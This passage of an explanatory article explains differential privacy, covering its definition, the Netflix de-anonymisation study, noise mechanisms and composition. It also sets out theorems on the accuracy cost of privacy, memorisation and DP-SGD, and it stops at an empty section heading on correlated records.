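# Differential privacy for learning from user data, and its limits on social and behavioural datasets

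## The problem of learning from user data and the definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition requiring that each possible output of an algorithm be nearly as likely whether or not the algorithm used any one person's data. Four computer scientists published the definition in 2006, with statistical databases in mind. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, regards it as a relatively mature technology that still lacks standards.

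A hospital wants to publish the number of its patients who have a certain disease. A company holds the purchases, messages or film ratings of millions of users and wants to train a model on them that predicts what a user will buy, type or watch next. Both want to give outsiders information about people in general, but outsiders may be able to use it to learn about one person in particular. Differential privacy addresses this common problem. Encryption and access controls do little to prevent it, because they protect the raw records, while the risk comes from the release, which outsiders are meant to read. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork points out that a database that answers questions can leak information even when it is working exactly as it should.

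### Why removing names is not enough

Organisations traditionally tried to protect people's privacy by removing names, addresses and account numbers from data before publishing it. Netflix, then a DVD rental service, did this in October 2006, when it offered a million-dollar prize for a better way of recommending films. It gave contestants 100,480,507 dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. Netflix said on the contest's web page that it had removed all identifying information. It also said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not find themselves in the data, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

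Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested this assurance in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, and roughly when. The attack scores every record in the file by how well it matches this knowledge, giving more weight to agreement on an obscure film than on a popular one. It accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it returns no match.

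An attacker needed little information to identify a subscriber's record. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were entirely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of the records. Without dates, an attacker could still identify 84% of subscribers from six correct ratings out of eight, if the films were outside the 500 most rated.

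The two researchers simulated these attackers and took the attackers' knowledge from the file itself. For a more realistic test, they used the Internet Movie Database, where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms of use limited them to a few dozen users. Two of these users matched a Netflix record, and the matches scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm the matches independently, and they present them as a proof of concept, not as evidence of how many users an attacker could identify. Still, a gap of 28 standard deviations is hard to attribute to chance, and one of the two records contained opinions on political, religious and gay-themed films that its owner had not posted publicly.

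The attack works because records of behaviour are sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny part of the catalogue, and for most of them no other subscriber in the file has even a moderately similar list. Almost any handful of entries can identify a subscriber, and the entries an attacker knows will differ from one target to the next, so the publisher cannot tell in advance what to delete. Netflix's alterations to the data did not prevent the attack. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in the file and compared the published ratings with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record and at most 5 of 229 in the other. Heavier changes would have spoiled the data for the contest.

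Publishing totals instead of records reduces the risk to privacy but does not remove it. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give a simple example in which an analyst knows that a certain Mr. X is in a medical database. The analyst asks how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. Both answers are totals over a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr. X carries the trait. A database could refuse such pairs of questions, but a refusal can also reveal information, and no procedure can recognise every dangerous pair if analysts may phrase questions freely enough. Each exact total is an equation about the records behind it, so someone who collects enough exact tables can solve for the records. A reconstruction theorem, one of the theorems on accuracy, establishes how much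 error the tables need to prevent this.

### Dalenius's aim and the smoking example

If deleting names and publishing totals both fail, the data holder needs a clearer idea of what to promise. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed one in 1977. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) restates it as the aim that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without access. Cryptographers hold encryption to much the same standard, that an eavesdropper should learn nothing from an encrypted message that they could not work out without it. Encryption can meet that standard because the eavesdropper and the intended reader are different people, but with a published statistic they may well be the same person.

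*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates the problem with an example. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, rise. Her insurer has learned something about her from the study, so by Dalenius's standard her privacy has suffered. But her premiums would rise whether or not the study included her data. The finding itself harmed her, though it may also lead her to quit smoking. If a study could not affect any smoker in this way, nobody could learn anything about smoking from it.

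The parable shows why one might not want to meet Dalenius's aim. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2006) announced a theorem that no useful release can meet this aim, and Dwork and Naor give the details. They start from a release that is useful in the sense that its readers learn answers they could not have guessed beforehand. They then create side information by masking a secret about somebody with random-looking bits extracted from those answers. The masked secret is nearly worthless on its own, but anyone who also has the release can compute the bits and remove the mask. Adding noise to the release does not break the argument as long as the release stays useful.

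Dwork and Naor give an everyday example in which a person's exact height is a secret. Someone who hears that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little about her height until a database supplies the average. Dwork and Naor concede that the attacker in their proof is contrived, but they conclude that the obstacle is the database's usefulness, so any workable promise of privacy has to account for what the attacker already knows.

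This can happen even if Terry Gross is not in the database and Mary is not in the study. Dalenius compared what people know about Mary before and after the release. Because that can change even when she is not in the study, differential privacy instead compares the release made with her data to the one that would have been made without it. An insurer may still learn from the release that smokers get cancer, and may apply that to Mary. People dispute whether this comparison captures what they want from privacy when other people's records reveal a good deal about Mary, and a section below covers that dispute.

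### The definition

The definition first appeared in a conference paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith in 2006, under the name of indistinguishability. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of that paper, state it for a randomised algorithm M, that is, one that makes some of its choices by the equivalent of flipping coins. Let x and x′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ in exactly one unit, for example in the presence of one person's record. In its most widely used form, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and for every set S of possible outputs,

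Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that adding or removing one unit of the data can raise the probability of any set of outputs to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a very small amount δ. The original definition has δ = 0, a case called pure differential privacy. The inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped, so it limits decreases in probability as well as increases.

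The probabilities in the formula come only from the algorithm's own random choices. The formula does not depend on where the data came from, what the attacker already knows or how much computing power the attacker has, and it must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unusual. A deterministic algorithm can therefore satisfy it only by giving the same output whatever the data, so an exact count is never differentially private, however many people it covers.

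The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how far one unit can shift the probabilities. The maximum factor, e^ε, is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. The mathematics does not determine a correct value for ε, and Dwork calls the choice a social question. But if ε is much smaller than 1/n for a dataset of n people, the output is useless, because replacing all n people would hardly change it. A useful statistic therefore has to leak a measurable amount, whereas cryptographers usually require leakage far smaller than 1/n.

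Even a very small slack δ can allow serious privacy failures. An algorithm that publishes each complete record in a file of a million people with probability one in a million satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, yet it exposes an average of one person completely per run. Dwork and colleagues find this unpalatable and advise a δ much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the file. Pure differential privacy, which sets δ to zero, rules out this algorithm at any ε. The probability of publishing someone's record is zero if they are not in the file, and zero multiplied by e^ε is still zero, so the probability must also be zero if they are in it.

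The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as one unit. Under what NIST calls *event-level privacy*, neighbouring datasets differ in a single event, such as one transaction or one row of a table. Under a user-level guarantee, they differ in everything that one person contributed. Other systems use a unit in between, such as a day of use. The value of ε alone does not show which unit is used, although the protection can differ greatly between them. Dwork and Roth describe a man who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops, from which an analyst might guess that he has type 2 diabetes. The change is visible only across many purchases, so a guarantee whose unit is one purchase hides it much less well than it hides each purchase.

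The definition of neighbouring datasets can also double ε. Some definitions count two datasets as neighbours if one has an extra record, others if one record has a different value. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with ε = 1 under the first convention may have ε = 2 under the second.

### Randomised response and the noisy count

The oldest differentially private method predates the definition by some forty years. S. L. Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for surveys on topics people tend to be evasive about. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, describes a version with two coins. The respondent flips the first coin in private and answers truthfully if it comes up tails. If it comes up heads, the respondent flips the second coin and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth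 is.

A person whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A person whose true answer is no says "yes" only when both coins come up heads, with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no". Neighbouring datasets here differ in one respondent's true answer, and the definition requires a ratio of at most e^ε, so the method satisfies it with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. A "yes" is only weak evidence that the respondent's true answer is yes, and the respondent can always say that the coins produced it.

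The survey still works, because the coins distort the total in a known way. If a share p of the respondents would truthfully answer "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 respondents say "yes". Setting 1/4 + p/2 equal to 0.3 gives p = 0.1, so the best estimate is that the true answer is "yes" for 1,000 of them. The coins give this estimate a standard deviation of about 87 people.

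In general, the respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 99.97%, so only about one respondent in 3,000 gives a false answer, and the privacy guarantee is much weaker than at ε = 1.

In the second method, a trusted holder of the data computes the true answer and adds noise before publishing it. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the statistic, which is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. A count of people has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. Dwork and colleagues proved that it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. At scale λ, its density at y is e^(−|y|/λ)/(2λ).

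For a count with ε = 1, the scale is 1. Say the hospital has 100 patients with the disease, and the neighbouring dataset, with one more patient in it, has 101. The density of a published value of 103 is e^(−3)/2, or about 0.025, in the first case and e^(−2)/2, or about 0.068, in the second, which is e times as large. For any published value, the distances from 100 and from 101 differ by at most 1, so the exponents differ by at most 1 and the densities by a factor of at most e, as ε = 1 requires.

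The published count will be within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time. This error does not grow with the number of patients, so it matters a great deal for a village in which two people have the disease and hardly at all for a country. A whole table of counts can need no more noise in each cell than a single count does. If the hospital sorts its patients by age into ten groups, one more patient changes only one cell, by 1, so the sensitivity of the entire table is still 1. Sums are harder because one very rich person can change a total of incomes by an enormous amount. The data holder has to cap each income before adding them up and then scale the noise to the cap.

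### What an attacker can learn at a given ε

Bayes' rule makes the ratio of probabilities easier to interpret by converting it into a change in an attacker's beliefs. An attacker might know every record in the hospital's file except Mary's, and think there is a 1% chance that Mary is in the file, which is odds of 1 to 99. Once the hospital publishes its output, the attacker should multiply these odds by the probability of that output with Mary in the file, divided by its probability without her. Pure differential privacy keeps this ratio at or below e^ε. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

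Dwork and colleagues prove that, for an attacker who knows all the other records, limiting the change in belief in this way is equivalent to limiting the change in the output probabilities. The dispute over correlated records is largely about whether this attacker is the most dangerous one possible, which depends on how the records relate to one another.

The bound also depends on how neighbours are defined. Suppose the attacker knows that Mary is in the file and wonders whether her record shows the disease. If the hospital defined neighbours by adding or removing one record, the general bound for this question has 2ε in place of ε, and the attacker's belief could rise from 1% to 6.9% at ε = 1.

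Statisticians may prefer to think of the attacker as running a hypothesis test. The attacker looks at the output and declares whether Mary's record is in the data. The false-positive rate is the probability of declaring the record present when it is absent, and the power is the probability of declaring it present when it is present. Both are probabilities of the same set of outputs under neighbouring datasets, so by the definition the power is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ in the relaxed form. Dwork and colleagues credit this reading to Wasserman and Zhou (2010). Researchers who attack trained models use the same two rates. In their standard attack, membership inference, they guess whether a given record was in the training data.

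At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of absent people as present can detect at most 2.7% of those who are present. At ε = 8, the same formula gives 2,981%, which doesn't limit the test because it exceeds 100%. Applying the definition to the opposite declaration, that Mary is absent, gives a limit of 99.97%. The multiplicative bound restricts detection at ε = 8 only when the false-positive rate is below about one in 3,000. The table lists these limits for several values of ε, with δ = 0.

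| ε | e^ε | A belief of 1% can rise to | A belief of 50% can rise to | Highest power at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 3 | 2.9% | 75% | 3% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 17% | 95% | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These are ceilings, so an actual algorithm may reveal less. The two methods above do reach their ceilings on belief. A "yes" in the two-coin survey raises a belief of 1% to exactly the 2.9% in the table, and any noisy count of 101 or more in the hospital example shifts the odds by the full factor of e. For a complicated procedure such as training a neural network, researchers have to measure the gap between the proven ceiling and what attackers achieve.

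### Further processing, repeated releases and groups

Practitioners rely constantly on three rules that follow from the definition. The simplest is post-processing. Whatever anyone does with a differentially private output, without going back to the raw data, satisfies the same guarantee with the same ε and δ. The hospital can round a noisy count of 102.6 to 103, or change a noisy count of −0.8 to zero, without weakening the guarantee. The rule also covers an attacker who combines the output with every other database in the world. If the linkage attack that worked on the Netflix file were tried on a differentially private release, an attacker with the Internet Movie Database would learn nearly the same things about a subscriber whether or not the release had used that subscriber's ratings.

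Each new release from the same data, however, weakens the privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, the values of ε add up, as do any δs, so a count published at ε = 0.5 and another at ε = 0.3 together satisfy ε = 0.8. This holds even if an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first, or if the releases come from institutions that have never coordinated. Dwork and colleagues imagine two hospitals that share some of their patients and separately publish analyses with the same ε. A patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε for the two publications together. Many earlier notions of privacy had no such rule, and two releases that were each acceptable could be disastrous in combination.

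Composition also accounts for an attack in which an analyst repeats a question and averages the noisy answers. If the analyst asks for the same count a hundred times and gets fresh noise of scale 1 each time, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.14, which makes the true count clear. The privacy loss for the hundred answers adds up to ε = 100, which is too large for the guarantee to have any practical meaning. Dwork concludes that storing the first answer and repeating it would not be enough, because an analyst can reword the question and no program can always recognise that two questions are equivalent. The data holder has to keep a running total of the privacy loss and stop answering once it reaches the budget.

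Group privacy covers several units that change together. If changing one unit multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, then changing k units multiplies it by at most e^(kε), so a guarantee of ε for one unit gives a guarantee of kε for a group of k. If a family of five all take part in a survey with ε = 1, the guarantee for the family is ε = 5, which allows a factor of about 148. An attacker who knows everyone else's answers, and knows that either all five took part or none did, could go from a 1% belief that they took part to a belief of about 60%. Protection is deliberately weaker for larger groups, since a statistical database exists to reveal facts about large groups.

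The same rule converts a guarantee from one unit to another. The average subscriber in the Netflix file had contributed 209 ratings. If Netflix had published statistics with ε = 1 and a single rating as the unit, the guarantee for everything the average subscriber contributed would have been ε = 209, which is no meaningful protection. To offer ε = 1 at user level, Netflix would have had to set the noise according to the most that one subscriber could change the statistic. Thousands of subscribers had each rated more than a thousand films, so Netflix would have needed to cap the number of ratings counted per subscriber, even to publish only the total number of ratings. With a cap of 200, the noise would need a scale of 200, compared with 1 for the event-level guarantee.

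A vendor of privacy software may assure buyers that its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in the data. Near, Darais and colleagues wrote NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations think consistently about such claims.

### Noise from a trusted holder or from each user's device

The hospital's noisy count and the two-coin survey differ in whom the patient or respondent has to trust. In the central model, a trusted holder collects the raw records and adds noise to what it publishes, as the hospital does. The guarantee covers only what the published output reveals. It gives no protection against the holder, a dishonest employee, or a thief who copies the raw file.

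In the local model, each person's device adds the noise before any data leaves it. A simple example is a browser that flips two coins before reporting whether its user has changed the home page. Browser and phone makers have collected usage data with more elaborate schemes of this kind. Only the user holds the true answer, so the guarantee protects the user's privacy from the company as well as from the public.

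Randomizing each answer locally makes the estimated count less accurate than adding noise centrally. In the survey of 10,000 people, the coins gave the count a standard deviation of 87 people. If a trusted holder had instead added Laplace noise at the same ε of ln 3, the standard deviation would have been about 1.3 people. The local error also grows with the square root of the number of respondents, while the central error stays the same. With a million respondents, the local error would be about 870 people and the central error still about 1.3. An error of 870 in a million is tolerable for a company that wants to know whether a tenth of its users have some common setting, but it is too large for measuring a habit that only a few hundred of them share.

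## Theorems on how much accuracy privacy costs

### Rebuilding records from noisy counts

An outsider who collects enough exact tables can work out the individual records from them, so a data holder needs to know how much error in the tables would prevent this. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) gave an answer three years before differential privacy was defined, and led directly to that definition. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) restates the result for an attacker who knows everything about the n people in a file except one fact about each, such as whether a hospital patient has a certain disease. The attacker may ask how many patients of some description have the disease, but not about anyone by name. Every answer is wrong by at most E people.

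Suppose that no two patients share the same description and that the attacker asks how many patients in each possible group are sick. The attacker then picks any list of diagnoses whose counts are all within E of the answers. This list is wrong about at most 4E patients. If it recorded more than 2E sick patients as healthy, one of the questions would have covered exactly those patients. Their true count would be above 2E and the list's count would be zero, so an answer within E of the true count would be more than E from the list's count, and the attacker would have rejected the list. The same reasoning applies to healthy patients recorded as sick, so the list has at most 2E mistakes of each kind.

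With an error of 5% of n, the attacker therefore recovers at least 80% of the diagnoses. If half the patients had the disease, guessing would recover only half of the diagnoses. But if only 1% had it, the attacker would get 99% right by guessing that nobody did, so for rare traits the theorem matters only when the error is much smaller. The attack is also impractical, since even a file of 100 patients has about 10^30 possible groups.

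The attack in a second theorem by Dinur and Nissim needs far fewer questions. The attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, with the number of questions proportional to n, and finds a list that fits the answers by linear programming, a fast standard way to solve linear inequalities. If two lists disagree about m patients, their counts for a random group typically differ by about √m. A list that fits every answer to within E is therefore wrong about at most some multiple of E² patients. The attack works if E is well below √n. In a file of 10,000 patients, √n is 100, or 1% of the file. If the hospital's answers are all within 10 patients of the truth, the attacker's list is wrong about at most a small multiple of 100 patients.

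An efficient attack still works when only three quarters of the answers are accurate, so the hospital cannot protect itself by giving a few bad ones. The attacker can ask about random groups or about groups defined by ordinary combinations of attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Other families of questions are safer. For example, a table that puts each patient in one cell does not allow this attack, and a data holder can publish it under differential privacy with an error far below √n.

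An error large enough to stop reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a data holder who discards a random half of the records and answers every question by scaling up results from the other half. The answers are off by roughly √n and nobody can reconstruct the discarded records, but the release may expose everyone in the remaining half.

### The error of a single share in the two models

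A data holder who wants only one statistic loses much less accuracy. Suppose a company with 10,000 users wants to estimate the share who have some habit, at ε = 1. In the central model, it adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε = 1 to the count. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, so the noise in the count has a standard deviation of about 1.41 people. Dividing by 10,000 gives a standard deviation of about 0.00014 for the noise in the share.

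In the local model, each user's device uses randomised response, which at ε = 1 reports the truth with probability 73.1%. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, relate this form of randomised response to the general theory of local privacy. If a share p of users have the habit, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.269 + 0.462p. Correcting for the false answers, as in the two-coin survey, means subtracting 0.269 from the observed share and dividing by 0.462, which more than doubles any error in that share. When p is one half, the share of "yes" among 10,000 independent reports has a standard deviation of √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.005/0.462, or about 0.011. This is roughly 77 times the figure for the central model.

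This comparison slightly overstates the error the local model adds, because the 0.011 includes sampling error, which arises because the 10,000 users may not be typical of a larger population. The random answers alone contribute 0.0096, which is 68 times the central noise. If the company does treat its users as a sample, both models have a sampling error of 0.005. The central noise is then negligible, and the local model's total error is about twice the central model's.

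For small ε, the factor 0.462 becomes approximately ε/2, so the local noise is about 1/(ε√n), while the central noise is √2/(εn). Halving ε doubles both. A local survey would need about 46 million users to match the central noise for 10,000 users at ε = 1.

Duchi and colleagues proved that every local method has at least this much error, up to a constant factor, even if the company adjusts each user's randomisation based on earlier reports. In the central model, *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022) proves that Laplace noise gives close to the lowest possible error when estimating a mean.

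### Many questions about the same people

Companies and statistical offices rarely stop at one number. Under basic composition, 100 counts at ε = 0.1 each cost ε = 10 in total. The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork and Roth set out in their textbook, gives a smaller total in exchange for a small slack δ. For k releases at ε each, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, the first term is 5.26 and the second 1.05, so the total is about 6.3.

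Simple addition covers the worst case, in which every answer shifts an attacker's odds about Mary as far as it can in the same direction. Because each answer has fresh noise, some answers point towards her presence and others away from it, so their effects partly cancel. The first term covers these fluctuations, which grow only with √k, and the second covers the slight average drift towards the truth. The slack δ allows for the rare run in which almost all the answers point the same way.

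The theorem helps only when there are many releases, each with a small ε. At ε = 0.1 each, it gives a smaller total than simple addition from the 35th release onwards. At ε = 1 each, this version never does, because its second term alone exceeds k, the total from simple addition. For 10,000 counts at ε = 0.01 each, the theorem also gives a total of about 6.3, whereas simple addition gives 100. To keep the total at 6.3 under simple addition, the data holder would have to add noise of scale 1,600 to each count instead of 100.

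By the same calculation, the error grows with the number of quantities. Suppose each record holds d yes-or-no attributes and the data holder wants the share of people with each. One person can change all d counts, so the data holder has to divide the privacy budget among them. With simple addition, each count gets ε/d, and the error in each share is of order d/(εn). With advanced composition, each count gets roughly ε/√d, which reduces the error to order √d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors.

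Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that growth with √d is unavoidable in general. They used fingerprinting codes, a tool for tracing pirated films. A distributor hides a different string of d bits in each customer's copy. Several customers may combine their copies into a pirate version, but wherever all their strings have the same bit, the pirate version must have it too. The distributor can trace any such version to at least one of the customers who made it, and almost never accuses an innocent one.

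Suppose each record in a dataset is one customer's string. If an algorithm estimates every share to within 1/3, its answer is at least 2/3 wherever all the records have a 1, and at most 1/3 wherever they all have a 0. Rounding the answers gives a string that the distributor could trace, so an attacker can name someone in the dataset. If that person's record were absent, the attacker would almost never name them. The output therefore depends too heavily on one record for the algorithm to be differentially private, provided δ is well below 1/n. There are codes for n people whose strings are about n² bits long, so an accurate private algorithm for d attributes needs data from at least about √d people.

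The table compares this with the requirements in other settings, for a fixed error and a fixed moderate ε. The figures omit constants and some logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirement grows, not how many people a real survey would need. The local figures follow Duchi and colleagues' lower bound.

| Attributes (d) | No privacy: ln d | Central, δ > 0: √d | Central, δ = 0: d | Local: d ln(2d) |
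|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 10,000 | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 15 million |

Without privacy, a small sample can estimate a very large number of proportions. Privacy requires a larger sample, and the gap widens as the number of proportions, d, grows. In *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, Duchi and Rogers (2019) extended the analysis of the local model to every value of ε. The mean-squared error for d averages estimated from n people is of order d/n times d/min(ε, ε²). At ε = 1, a local survey of 100 attributes needs on the order of 100 times as many people as a survey without privacy for the same error. Raising ε above 1 reduces the squared error only by a factor of ε.

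The number of questions matters less than the number of attributes, d. To answer a set of counting questions, a central algorithm by Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum needs data from a number of people that grows with √d times the logarithm of the number of questions. Bun and colleagues proved that this is nearly the best possible for some large sets of questions. The algorithm can be much more accurate than adding independent noise to each answer, because the answers to many questions about the same attributes constrain one another.

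### Rare cases and memorisation

A trained model also has to handle cases it has seen hardly any examples of. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as pictures of different bird species from different angles. A few are common, but the rare ones together make up much of the data. In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once.

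If such a subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, more cases from it are likely to appear, and a model that has memorised the single example's label may classify them correctly. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the label brings almost no benefit. A learner cannot distinguish the two cases from one example, so to come close to the best possible accuracy it has to memorise the label in both, including the labels of some outliers that will never be useful.

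Feldman measures memorisation by how much including an example in the training data raises the probability that the model gives it its recorded label. His main theorem shows that when a model fails to fit an example that is the only one from its subpopulation, its error rises by the expected frequency of that subpopulation. He applies this to 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations under a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a model that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

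Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose an example's label can't be predicted from the rest of the data, and m labels are equally likely. A private model predicts the right label with probability at most e^ε/m + δ. With ten labels and ε = 1, that is about 27%, compared with 10% for guessing. Once ε exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3, the limit is above 100% and the theorem implies no loss of accuracy. With 10,000 possible labels, such as the items in a shop's catalogue, the limit is still about 30% at ε = 8. The loss implied by the theorem therefore depends on the number of possible labels as well as on ε.

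Differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups. In another of Feldman's examples, two groups each contain 5,000 subpopulations, but one supplies 50,000 data points and the other 10,000. At ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, privacy adds at least about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. More data from the smaller group would reduce its added error, because fewer of its subpopulations would appear only once.

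Behavioural data seem particularly exposed to this problem. Most subscribers in the Netflix file that Narayanan and Shmatikov studied had no close match, and unusual combinations of purchases, routes or phrases are common too. A user-level guarantee treats all of one person's records as a single unit, so a habit that appears a hundred times in those records and nowhere else is no easier to learn than one that appears once. Memorising a unique history is useful only if other people later show the same pattern and the model cannot predict their behaviour from more common patterns. For example, a viewer's mixture of films may be unique even though each preference in it is widespread.

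Some evidence from images supports the theory. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) identified memorised examples in standard image datasets. Removing them from training reduced accuracy significantly, and the prediction for a visually similar test image depended on many of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. *When is memorization of irrelevant training data necessary for high-accuracy learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues) constructs learning problems in which an accurate model must retain even irrelevant details of its training examples. However, a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. The argument gives a reason to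 expect some loss of accuracy on rare patterns in behavioural data, but does not estimate how much.

### A limit on noise in DP-SGD

The theorems above apply to any private algorithm. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, January 2026) gives a limit for DP-SGD, the usual method of private training. DP-SGD caps each example's gradient at a size C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum for each batch. The paper considers one pass through the data, shuffled at random into M equal batches. It assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other capped gradients in each batch, and that the gradient of the record in question reaches the cap.

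This attacker can subtract everything except the noise and the target's own contribution. After rescaling, M numbers remain, all standard Gaussian noise, except that one has 1/σ added to it if the target was present. The largest of M Gaussian values is typically about √(2 ln M), so an addition bigger than that tends to stand out. The attacker declares the target present if any number exceeds 1/σ.

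The resulting theorem is that either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the attacker does substantially better than guessing. If the attacker does better, the gap κ between the attacker's best error rates and the line for random guessing is at least (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). For 1,000 batches, the noise threshold is about 0.27. Below it, the simple attack detects a present record at least half the time, with a false-positive rate of at most 11%. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, to 0.24 at 5,000 batches and 0.17 at 23 million. If the trainer instead selects examples independently for each batch, the noise threshold is the same, but the lower bound on κ is about 37% smaller.

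Ertan and van Dijk's general formula implies that a trainer who uses less noise than the theorem's threshold cannot claim an ε below about 1 for one pass, but it does not rule out ε = 3 or ε = 8. Reaching the threshold is not enough for strong privacy either. For a standard set of 50,000 images in batches of 128, a separate numerical calculation gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass with noise at the threshold, and at least 219 after 25 passes. A trainer who wants a single-digit ε therefore needs considerably more noise than the theorem requires.

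The theorem also does not show how much the noise lowers accuracy, which Ertan and van Dijk tested separately. After 25 passes, noise lowered accuracy on the same images from 82% to 43% with batches of 128, but only from 80% to 62% with batches of 512. They chose most training settings for runs without noise, so better tuning might narrow these gaps. Larger batches help because the trainer divides the noise by the batch size. Going from 128 to 4,096 images raises the threshold from 0.29 to 0.45, but the noise in the average gradient falls to about a twentieth. But the model then gets far fewer updates per pass, and further passes weaken the privacy guarantee.

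A trainer can respond to this result by accepting a moderate ε, using larger batches, or changing how the algorithm caps and combines gradients. If the trainer releases only the finished model, outsiders see much less than the theorem's attacker does, but proving a better guarantee for this case requires a different analysis. Ertan and van Dijk also suggest definitions that require protection for most datasets instead of every possible one. The guarantee would then depend on assumptions about the data, which would remove part of what makes differential privacy attractive.

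### When the worst case does not apply

A lower bound on error usually means that every private algorithm has large error on some dataset or population, which may not resemble a company's actual data. Likewise, a reconstruction theorem for one family of questions does not mean that every published table exposes the data behind it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many datasets may be compatible with the same published statistics. An attacker who finds one may therefore not have found the real one.

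The dimension bounds apply to algorithms that must estimate d separate shares accurately, and some problems are easier than that. A model with a million parameters, for example, may predict well without getting each parameter right. For some private learning problems, *The Power of Sampling* (2021) gives error bounds that do not grow with the number of dimensions. If records have only a few attributes, the data holder can publish a noisy count for every combination of them, which may need fewer people than the general bound suggests.

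Duchi and colleagues cite work by Stephen Fienberg and others, who found that known private methods could give unacceptably poor tables and argued for weaker guarantees in some cases. They also cite a result by Adam Smith that, for some estimates in the central model, the accuracy lost to privacy becomes negligible as the dataset grows. These findings can both be right, because the first concerns particular methods on detailed tables and the second simpler estimates from large samples.

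When a private estimate is inaccurate, the cause may be the method used rather than privacy itself. When Duchi and colleagues estimated rates of drug use in the local model, a method designed to match their lower bound on error had about a fifth of the mean-squared error of the standard Laplace method, with the same privacy guarantee and the same amount of computation.

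## Theorems on what is protected when people's records are correlated

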